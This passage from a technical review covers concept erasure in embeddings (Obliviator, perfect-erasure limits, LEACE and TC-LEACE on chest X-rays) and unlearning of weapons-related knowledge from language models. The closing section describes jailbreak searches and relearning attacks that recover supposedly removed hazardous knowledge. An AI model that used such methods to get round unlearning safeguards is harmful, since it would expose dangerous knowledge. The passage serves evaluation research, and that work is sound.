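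¼ × (average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups).

The matching attack on PFRNet and PE-MIU exploited the same kind of difference.

In the earlier example, where x is 0 in one group and +1 or −1 in the other, HSIC is zero with the ordinary product as the kernel. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), the average similarity is 0.755 within groups and 0.368 between them, so HSIC is 0.097 and detects the dependence.

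A low estimate of dependence from a finite sample is weaker evidence than a true value of zero. Each embedding is perfectly similar to itself, which pushes the estimate above zero even for independent data. A small positive value could therefore be noise or a weak dependence, and it may be impossible to tell which without many examples.

HSIC also depends on the scale of the embedding. Dividing every x in the example by ten reduces HSIC from 0.097 to about 0.00004, although |x| still reveals the attribute perfectly. A network trained to minimize HSIC could therefore lower it by shrinking its output. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. both normalize the embeddings to prevent this.

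### How Obliviator works

Obliviator changes finished embeddings over several rounds. Let X be the original embedding, X′ the input to the current round, R its output, and Y the task label, if one is available. Each round has two steps:

1. A new encoder, a network with one hidden layer, learns to minimize HSIC(R, C) − τ₁ HSIC(R, X) − τ₂ HSIC(R, X′) − τ₃ HSIC(R, Y). The first term penalizes dependence on the attribute, and the others reward dependence on what the embedding should preserve. The constants τ set their relative importance.
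2. A realignment step looks for functions of R that vary as closely as possible with X′, X and Y but have zero covariance with the attribute. This is an eigenvalue problem with a direct solution. The outputs of the strongest functions become the next round's input.

The encoder's objective includes X and X′ even when task labels are available. HSIC combines many dependencies into one number, so training may discard a weak dependency to improve the total. Information that contributes little to HSIC(R, Y) may contribute more to HSIC(R, X).

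The realigned functions have zero covariance with the attribute, so their output is linearly guarded on the training data. Realignment also shrinks the embedding. In one run on biographies, using BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the embedding had shrunk from 768 dimensions to three by the time gender accuracy was about 60%. Profession accuracy was still around 85%.

Repeating the erasure step matters. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without realignment, gender accuracy fell and then levelled off above chance, whether the encoder had one hidden layer or four. The last few points of accuracy are the slowest to remove. On ordinary BERT embeddings, without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

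### Whether Obliviator stops all adversaries

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with INLP, FaRM, KRaM and other methods on three tasks: predicting professions from biographies while hiding gender, predicting sentiment from tweets while hiding race, and predicting mentions of other users from tweets while hiding race. With ordinary BERT embeddings and no task labels, the best earlier method left the hidden attribute predictable at 8 points above chance on biographies, 9 on sentiment and 12 on mentions. When BERT had been trained further on the task, the gaps were 12 to 14 points. Obliviator reduced prediction of the hidden attribute to about chance in every case.

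The Obliviator paper describes the goal of erasure as protection against "all adversaries" and concludes that Obliviator consistently achieves full erasure. Each reported accuracy is the highest from ten attacks, three by neural networks with two hidden layers and seven by SVMs with different settings. On biographies, random forests and a network with five hidden layers were also tested, and they recovered less information about gender. The five-layer network could barely predict gender even for the examples it was trained on, which is good evidence that the two gender groups overlap.

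Another of their results shows why testing with a few attackers is not enough. When they trained the four-layer encoder without realignment, their neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while an SVM was right about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of dimensions with the realignment step, the networks did about as well as the SVM. The information had been there before realignment, but the networks had not learned to use it. A better attacker might likewise find information in Obliviator's final embeddings that these attackers missed. The researchers did not try Song and Shmatikov's conversion attack.

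Accuracy can also hide leakage when the groups differ in size. In the sentiment data, 63% of tweets belong to one group. Suppose that, given the embedding, the probability of belonging to that group were 51% for half the tweets and 75% for the other half. The best guess for every tweet would still be the larger group, so accuracy would stay at 63%, but the embedding would contain about 0.045 bits of information about race.

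The theory doesn't justify the words "all adversaries" either. To save time and memory, Obliviator replaces the Gaussian kernel with at most 6,000 random features. Zero covariance with finitely many features does not imply independence, and training only brings the estimated covariance close to zero. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem. Their experiments support the narrower claim that Obliviator resisted stronger attackers than earlier methods did.

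On biographies, the loss in task accuracy was similar for BERT and GPT-2, and smaller for LLaMA and DeepSeek. Akbari and colleagues found that DeepSeek lost only a little accuracy when Obliviator could use profession labels. They infer that the loss reflects how a particular model has learned to encode gender and profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two.

The accuracy lost to erasure also depends on how strongly the unwanted attribute correlates with the task. When race and sentiment were uncorrelated, reducing the accuracy of race prediction to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by about one point, but when they were strongly correlated, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Preparing the embeddings first may reduce this loss. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) separates the unwanted attribute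 from the task information before applying existing erasure methods. This raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information an embedding can keep if it reveals nothing about the attribute. Suppose an eraser computes R from X alone. Since R depends on C only through X,

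I(X;R) = I(C;R) + I(X;R|C).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second can't exceed H(X|C), the uncertainty about the embedding that remains once the attribute is known. So I(X;R) ≤ H(X|C). If every embedding occurs in only one group, as they assume, H(X|C) equals H(X) − H(C), and perfectly erasing an attribute with two equally common values loses at least one bit of information about the embedding.

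Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that an eraser can reach the limit if the groups' distributions have the same set of probabilities, even if these belong to different embeddings. The eraser then pairs each embedding in one group with an equally common embedding in the other and gives both the same output. If the probabilities differ, the eraser can still hide the attribute perfectly by assigning some outputs at random, but it loses more information.

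An eraser that keeps the most bits doesn't always keep the useful ones. Suppose half the people are women and half are men, three quarters of the women are nurses and the rest surgeons, and the proportions are reversed for men. The eraser that reaches the limit gives one output for female nurses and male surgeons, and another for female surgeons and male nurses. The output shows whether someone's profession is typical of their gender, but it can't be used to predict either gender or profession on its own.

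On artificial data, this pairing method reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information but leaked the attribute. FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute but squeezed the embeddings into a small region and lost a lot of information. The theory assumes a finite set of possible embeddings with known probabilities. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of continuous dimensions, so the team estimated the distributions from samples. The guarantee of perfect erasure therefore applies only to the estimates.

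### A guarantee from reconstruction and independence

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler method that aims for the same limit. An encoder turns the embedding X into R, and a decoder tries to reconstruct X from R and the true attribute C. Training minimizes

mean squared reconstruction error + λ HSIC(R, C).

The decoder already receives the attribute, so the encoder has no need to include it in R. If R is independent of C, the equation above gives

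I(X;R) = H(X|C) − H(X|R,C).

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so R keeps as much information as any independent representation can. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

The theorem assumes independence, which is what protects the attribute, and proves that perfect reconstruction then preserves as much as possible. It also assumes that the attribute C and some hidden remaining content U together determine the embedding, that different combinations always give different embeddings, and that U is independent of C. The information-theoretic results apply to discrete variables. Simai and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to representations that meet these conditions, and that training might not produce one.

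The assumption about U is more restrictive than it sounds. In the example with nurses and surgeons, U is whether a person's profession is typical of their gender. All the assumptions hold, yet preserving U perfectly leaves no information about profession. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee performance on a task correlated with the attribute.

The method kept more task information than Obliviator on biographies, without using profession labels. The table compares the two methods at about the same gender accuracy, for which guessing gives 53.7%. Each range for Obliviator runs from its weaker to its stronger version.

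| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, no erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | not reported | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

The LLaMA comparison is at a level where gender is still fairly easy to predict. The better Obliviator version also loses about 15 points on DeepSeek, which is more than "mild". For each setting, Simai and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and reported the run with the best balance of utility and leakage, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

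Their main attacker was a network with five hidden layers. They also tried a smaller network, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier on BERT embeddings. These three classifiers scored within about 3 points of chance for gender in biographies and within 1 point for race in the sentiment data. In the mention data, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, 7 points above chance, while the smaller network reached 52.9%.

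Simai and colleagues also tested for independence without training a classifier. They computed HSIC on new data, shuffled the attribute labels 500 times, and recomputed it after each shuffle. If R and C are independent, HSIC with the true labels should exceed 95% of the shuffled values in only about one test in 20. They ran 20 tests at each sample size, each on a separate sample.

| Data and embedding | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
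|---|---|---|---|
| Mention, untreated BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment, untreated BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Each entry is the number of tests that rejected independence. Erasure reduced HSIC at least 84-fold in the mention data and 67-fold in the sentiment data, so the remaining dependence was weak. But the embeddings still did not meet the theorem's condition of independence, and a developer who tested only 1,000 tweets at a time would have found no sign of this.

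## Embeddings that pass the usual audits: chest X-rays and celebrity faces

Simai and colleagues tested whether an embedding was independent of the hidden attribute. That test does not account for the embedding's permitted use, which may itself reveal the attribute. In a case studied by He and colleagues, a hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). It does not want the embeddings to reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which drains air that has leaked around the lung, because a tube is evidence of invasive treatment.

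The study used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, on which experts had marked the collapsed lungs and the tubes.

| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 |

A tube is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so the two often appear together in X-rays, and image classifiers use this correlation. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier on another collection, in which 80% of the collapsed lungs had a tube. Its AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung was 0.94 with a tube and 0.77 without one.

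### What the diagnosis reveals by itself

In the Dunedin data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore guess, without seeing the embedding, whether there is a tube. He and colleagues call this imputation. Jayaraman and Evans had drawn attention to it in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), where three published attacks on trained models predicted people's attributes less accurately than guesses based on correlations in the data. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues call it fundamental leakage in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), because anyone who receives the result of a task also learns whatever can be inferred from that result.

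To see how well the diagnosis ranks images, draw one image with a tube and one without at random:

- With probability 0.881 × 0.891 = 0.785, only the image with the tube shows a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis ranks the pair correctly.
- With probability 0.119 × 0.109 = 0.013, only the image without the tube does, so the diagnosis ranks the pair wrongly.
- With probability 0.202, both have the same diagnosis, and the tie counts half.

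The AUROC is 0.785 + 0.101 = 0.886. In general, let π₁ be the share of images with the task label among those with the attribute, and π₀ the share among those without it. The best AUROC from the label alone is

0.5 + |π₁ − π₀|/2.

Here that is 0.5 + (0.881 − 0.109)/2 = 0.886, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling.

The diagnosis still leaves a lot open, since only 39% of the images with a collapsed lung show a tube. Conditional leakage is what the embedding adds for someone who already knows the diagnosis. With C for the tube, Y for the diagnosis and R for the embedding, the total information splits into two parts:

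I(C; R, Y) = I(C; Y) + I(C; R | Y).

I(C; Y) is imputation. In these data it accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.38 bits of uncertainty about the tube, and no change to the embedding can reduce it. I(C; R | Y) is the conditional leakage, which an eraser can reduce.

He and colleagues measure conditional leakage with a conditional AUROC, which compares only images with the same diagnosis. They compute an AUROC within each diagnosis group and average the two, weighting each by its number of pairs. Imputation can't raise this figure, because both images in every pair have the same diagnosis.

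### An attack that the usual audits missed

He and colleagues computed the embeddings with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and fitted LEACE to the embeddings of some patients. They trained attackers on the erased embeddings of other patients and tested the attackers on a third group. In each of five rounds, they tried logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers, and used whichever did better on validation data.

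LEACE passed two common audits. In the first, a developer trains a linear probe on the erased embeddings and checks that it does no better than chance. The probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees on the data used to fit it. In the second, a developer compares an attack's AUROC with the ceiling set by the task label, here the diagnosis. The best attack without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so the embeddings seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis reached a conditional AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797).

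The comparison with the ceiling can prove leakage but can't rule it out. If the embedding adds nothing to the diagnosis, any score computed from it is in effect a noisy version of the diagnosis. Its AUROC for the tube is

0.5 + (π₁ − π₀)(A − 0.5),

where A is the probability that an image with a collapsed lung gets a higher score than one without. Since A is at most 1, the AUROC can't exceed 0.886, and any attack that does exceed it proves conditional leakage. An attack may fall short simply because it ranks images with different diagnoses badly, and these make up 80% of the pairs.

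An attacker can fix this by sorting the images by diagnosis and using the embedding only to order those with the same diagnosis. With a conditional AUROC of 0.771, the overall AUROC would be 0.785 + 0.202 × 0.771 = 0.94, well above the ceiling. The attacker may well have the diagnoses, because people who train diagnostic models usually receive them with the embeddings.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on a comparison of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They built LEACE into the training of a network that encodes images for transmission, with a separate eraser for each task label. On celebrity faces, where the task was to detect a smile, a nonlinear attacker predicted gender from the embedding with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% from the task label alone. They concluded that the embedding revealed no more than the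 task prediction did. However, anyone with the label could reach 58.0% without the embedding, so the attack they tested was not the strongest available.

The hospital result depends partly on a small group of images. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and these appear in about half of the pairs used to compute the conditional AUROC. The result is still well above the scores from shuffled tube labels. He and colleagues repeated the attack 20 times with such labels, and the 97.5th percentile of the conditional AUROC was 0.578. Logistic regression, a weaker attacker, scored about the same in both diagnosis groups, 0.604 and 0.608.

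### Why no useful release can be independent in both senses

An embedding can be independent of the tube overall, or independent of it among patients with the same diagnosis. When the task and the attribute each have two values and are associated, no useful embedding can be both:

1. Take any yes-or-no question about the embedding, such as whether a score computed from it exceeds a threshold. Let h₁ be the share of "yes" answers among images with a collapsed lung, and h₀ the share among the rest.
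2. If the embedding is independent of the tube within each diagnosis, h₁ and h₀ are the same for images with and without a tube.
3. Among images with a tube, a share π₁ shows a collapsed lung, so the share of "yes" answers is h₀ + π₁(h₁ − h₀). Among images without a tube, it is h₀ + π₀(h₁ − h₀).
4. If the embedding is also independent of the tube overall, these two shares are equal, so (π₁ − π₀)(h₁ − h₀) = 0.
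5. The diagnosis and the tube are associated, so π₁ and π₀ differ, and h₁ must equal h₀. This holds for every question, so the embedding reveals nothing about the diagnosis.

For example, suppose a score flags 90% of images with a collapsed lung and 20% of other images, whether or not there is a tube. It then flags 82% of the images with a tube and 28% of those without, so the score is informative about the tube simply because it is useful for diagnosis.

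Researchers who study fair classification already knew this result. He et al. add a linear version, which replaces the shares with average scores. If an embedding is linearly guarded overall and its average still differs between diagnoses, its average must also differ between images with and without a tube in at least one diagnosis group. The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers designed for overall independence, such as Obliviator.

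The proof depends on the task having two labels. If a third diagnosis were equally common with and without a tube, an embedding that encoded only whether a patient had that diagnosis would be independent of the tube in both senses and still be somewhat useful.

Overall independence does not always prevent leakage, even when the task and the attribute are unrelated. Let Y and C be two fair coin flips, and let R be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

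| Task label Y | Attribute C | Release R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

R is 1 half the time in both attribute groups, so R alone gives no information about C. But anyone who also knows Y can work out C exactly, since C equals R when Y is 0 and is the opposite of R when Y is 1. The earlier example with nurses and surgeons has the same weakness, since anyone who knows a person's profession can infer their gender from the output.

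### The cost in diagnostic accuracy

Erasure with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC of a classifier with a hidden layer fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the diagnostic information was therefore still in the embeddings, but a linear classifier could use less of it.

This loss follows from making the averages equal. Suppose a collapsed lung raises a linear score by d on average, with or without a tube. Collapsed lungs are much more common among images with a tube, so the average score for those images would normally be 0.77d higher. To cancel this difference, images with a tube must score 0.77d lower than images with the same diagnosis but no tube. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only 0.23d above an image with neither, compared with d for a collapsed lung without a tube.

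The measurements fit this explanation. The AUROC for distinguishing images that show a collapsed lung and a tube from images that show neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For images that show a collapsed lung without a tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. Pairs of images that differed in tube status accounted for 73% of the total loss, or 0.128.

He and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula that estimates this part of the loss before anything is erased. The formula assumes the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. For the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, which is somewhat too high because LEACE equalizes the averages only approximately on new patients.

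### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes the average embeddings with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis. It keeps the difference between diagnoses, even though that difference contains some information about the tube. The method applies LEACE to two quantities. The first is C − 0.39 for images with a collapsed lung and zero for all others, and the second is C − 0.01 for images without a collapsed lung and zero for the rest. Here 0.39 and 0.01 are the shares of images with a tube in the two groups. If an embedding has no covariance with either quantity, it has no covariance with C within either group. The hospital needs both labels to fit the map, but can then apply it to new embeddings without knowing either label.

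| AUROC on new patients | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, classifier with a hidden layer | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

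TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the linear classifier's loss and left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE. Comparing the methods only by an attack that isn't given the diagnosis would wrongly suggest that TC-LEACE leaks more. That attack scores higher on TC-LEACE partly because TC-LEACE preserves the unwanted information that can be inferred from the diagnosis.

Logistic regression did slightly better after TC-LEACE, but only among images without a collapsed lung. In that group, TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube. He and colleagues therefore ran another test with the erasers fitted to the same embeddings that the hospital would release. Logistic regression then scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two groups after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The linear version of the proof predicts the small remainder after LEACE. A nonlinear attacker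 still reached a conditional AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

TC-LEACE suits a hospital that accepts that recipients will learn the diagnosis and whatever can be inferred from it. Stadler and colleagues caution that such inferences can themselves be harmful. In a set of face photographs they studied, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so a service that predicts attractiveness also reveals something about gender, which its users may not expect.

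An older method made the conditional leakage worse. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, subtract from each embedding the part that a linear regression predicts from the patient's recorded age, sex and race. In their tests, the AUROC of a linear classifier for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. When He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes, a nonlinear attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944, and it also rose for two other networks. The method shifts the embeddings of patients with a tube by the overall average difference between patients with and without one, which includes 0.77 times the average difference between diagnoses. This adds a new difference between patients who have the same diagnosis, and an attacker can use it to tell which of them has the tube.

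Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found similar limits when they used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from RAD-DINO embeddings of another X-ray collection. The AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683 with a linear probe, but only to 0.994 with a nonlinear one. They suggest that the linear probe's AUROC stayed above 0.5 because they fitted LEACE to single images and tested it on each patient's average embedding. Erasure did make diagnosis fairer by age. A model using embeddings from BiomedCLIP, another medical network, labelled sick patients as healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group. LEACE cut that gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

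### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To see how the results vary with the strength of the association, He and colleagues used the labels in CelebA, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They chose 100 pairs of labels in advance, with one label in each pair as the task and the other as the hidden attribute. Of these, 85 had enough images in every combination of the two labels. The difference between π₁ and π₀ ranged from almost zero to 0.68, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. They used four networks (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and reserved 80% of the people for the main experiment.

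| Attacker, after LEACE | AUROC averaged over pairs, range across networks |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear attacker, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Nonlinear attacker, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

Attackers who also knew the task label reached an average conditional AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC margin over 0.5.

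Comparing attacks with the imputation ceiling would usually have exposed the leakage here. Most of the associations were weak, so the average ceiling was only about 0.55, and the nonlinear attacker scored far above that. The comparison is most likely to miss leakage when the association is strong, as it is between tubes and collapsed lungs.

The advantage of TC-LEACE also depends on how strongly the task and the hidden attribute are associated. In the third of task-attribute pairs with the strongest associations, linear task classifiers lost 0.031 to 0.039 of AUROC after LEACE on pairs of images that differed in the hidden attribute, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the third with the weakest associations, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE. The improvement over all 85 task-attribute pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests,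 so the hypothesis He and colleagues had fixed in advance was not supported on this dataset.

He and colleagues tried to hide one attribute at a time, so their results don't show whether other attributes leak. Stadler and colleagues prove that if the input never makes the task label completely certain, any representation reveals at least as much about some attribute, beyond what the task label reveals, as it does about the task. That attribute may be contrived, but they also found the effect with ordinary ones. When they used adversarial training to hide whichever of 12 facial attributes leaked most, another attribute always leaked more than the representation revealed about the task.

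He and colleagues state several limits of their study. The realistic evidence comes from one attribute at one hospital, and they had explored the same X-rays before they fixed their hypotheses. The celebrity labels are stand-ins for sensitive attributes. All labels were binary, and the confidence intervals don't include variation from retraining the attackers.

They also had too few validation images to select the hospital attacker by its conditional AUROC, so they used its overall AUROC. For DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, this sometimes picked the weaker attacker. The resulting conditional AUROCs after LEACE were 0.671 and 0.648, while the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. They tested only linear erasers. They recommend that hospitals concerned about nonlinear attackers either use nonlinear erasure within task groups, which the paper does not develop, or restrict who receives the embeddings.

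## Dangerous knowledge unlearned from finished language models

The erasers in the last few sections leave the network unchanged, so they cannot protect a language model that people can download. Unlearning changes the model's weights instead. Training a new model without the dangerous text is expensive, so most unlearning methods train the finished model a little more. In 2024, one such method cut a model's score on weapons-related questions almost to the level of guessing. Later that year, other researchers showed that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

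### A benchmark of questions close to the danger

A public test of weapons knowledge could itself help someone build a weapon. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step, a neighbouring topic or one component. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) questions cover biology, computer security and chemistry, and each has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The published version has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in the first version.

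To test whether the proxy works, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had left out of the public set as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help with misuse, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. After unlearning, though, a low score may only mean that the model no longer produces the knowledge when asked.

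### How RMU works

The published version of the benchmark came with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on the model's activations, the representations of each token at an inner layer. Training needs two collections of text. For biology, the hazardous collection consisted of research papers related to the benchmark's topics, and the ordinary collection came from Wikipedia. RMU has four steps:

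1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and pick one random direction u.
2. Run hazardous text through the model that is being changed, and measure how far its activations at a chosen layer are from a fixed point in the direction u.
3. Run ordinary text through both models, and measure how far apart their activations are.
4. Adjust the weights of a few layers to make both distances small.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the loss as

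L = L_forget + α L_retain,

L_forget = average over hazardous text of Σₜ ‖M(t) − c u‖²,

L_retain = average over ordinary text of Σₜ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖².

M(t) is the activation for token t in the changed model, and M₀(t) is its activation in the frozen copy. The constant c sets how far to push the activation, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets.

If the first term reached zero, every hazardous token would have the same activation, and later layers could hardly distinguish between hazardous questions. But the released RMU model differs from the original in only three consecutive layers, so any weights in other layers that store dangerous facts are unchanged.

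Other methods work on the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and lowers the probability that the model gives to the unwanted text. Nothing tells it when to stop, so it can ruin the model. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer and minimizes

−(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p/p₀)),

where p and p₀ are the probabilities of the text under the changed and the original model, and σ is the logistic function. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2σ(β log(p/p₀)). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is down to 0.2 once the text is nine times less likely than before, so NPO eases off where gradient ascent keeps pushing.

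The early version of the WMDP paper used CUT, a predecessor of RMU. CUT pushed activations towards those of a model told that it is a novice, instead of in a random direction as RMU does. The table gives CUT's results on two open models.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
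| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The released RMU version of Zephyr-7B scores 30.3% on the biology questions. LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr's score only to 59.5% and left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. Linear probes trained on the activations of the CUT models did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for text that makes a model answer (a jailbreak) succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, it produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The jailbreak test used only one question from biology and one from computer security. Li and colleagues also state that CUT does not prevent relearning in open models.

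### Training on some facts and testing on others

How quickly an unlearned model relearns facts shows little about whether they were removed, unless there is a comparison model that never learned them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that are independent of one another.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

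I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

which means that the unlearned weights would be no different, apart from chance variation in training, if the true answer had been the other one. This extends mutual information from embeddings to knowledge in weights, by treating the fact itself as something that could have varied.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of independent facts that the model knows, and split it into two parts, T and V.
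2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V, because they cannot be inferred from the facts in T. It can undo a general tendency not to answer, which unlearning created for both parts. If accuracy on V rises well above chance, the facts in V must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They used the years of major 20th-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each run, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text the model should retain, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text, then retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, so that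 hiding the facts in only one format would not be enough.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. It was at least 88% for every method that preserved the model's other abilities. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean 52.8%, or 79% of the original's margin over chance. Even so, most of the knowledge remained. Accuracy on the event dates also recovered when RMU was applied so strongly that the model lost much of its other knowledge, so the need to preserve other abilities does not explain the failure.

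Two controls support this reading. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and trained a model that had never seen these facts on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest never exceeded 31.2%, so the training taught it almost nothing about the held-out facts. In the second, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They taught the birth years to the lower half of its layers, froze that half, and trained the upper half to stop giving the answers for some of the people. The model's accuracy on these hidden answers was 35%, and training it on some of them raised its accuracy on the others to 83%.

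Unlearning worked better on facts the researchers had recently taught the model. For the invented birth years, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so those two methods had left little to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are more superficial and easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks use such facts, so they may overestimate how well a method would remove knowledge acquired in the main training.

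The test can prove that knowledge remains but not that it is gone, as is also true of an attacker on embeddings. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts would do little to reveal the others. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent facts.

### Harmless text that brings knowledge back

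Further training can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training text contains no dangerous facts. Deeb and Roger found that training on subjects such as chemistry restored a model's forgotten knowledge of business. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2024) also found that knowledge returned after a small amount of further training, even on unrelated topics. In another 2024 experiment, researchers made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters, and it reproduced the passage.

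Researchers call this benign relearning. It matters even without an attacker, because a company that adapts an unlearned model to its own work might accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

The earlier BLUR benchmark paper had concluded that models recover forgotten knowledge more fully when they are trained further on text closer in topic to that knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, repeated its tests, including those on WMDP, and found the comparison unfair because the text sets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, and counting each model's best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well. However, these tests measure how closely the new answers match the original model's wording, so a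 model that goes from gibberish to fluent sentences could score higher without recovering any facts.

Their main experiment used a stricter measure. The model, Llama 2 7B, had learned about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The question was whether it would again give an author's full name when told the place and date of birth. One training set contained other facts about the forgotten authors. The other asked for names in the same form of words, but for authors the model had never unlearned. The researchers measured similarity of phrasing as

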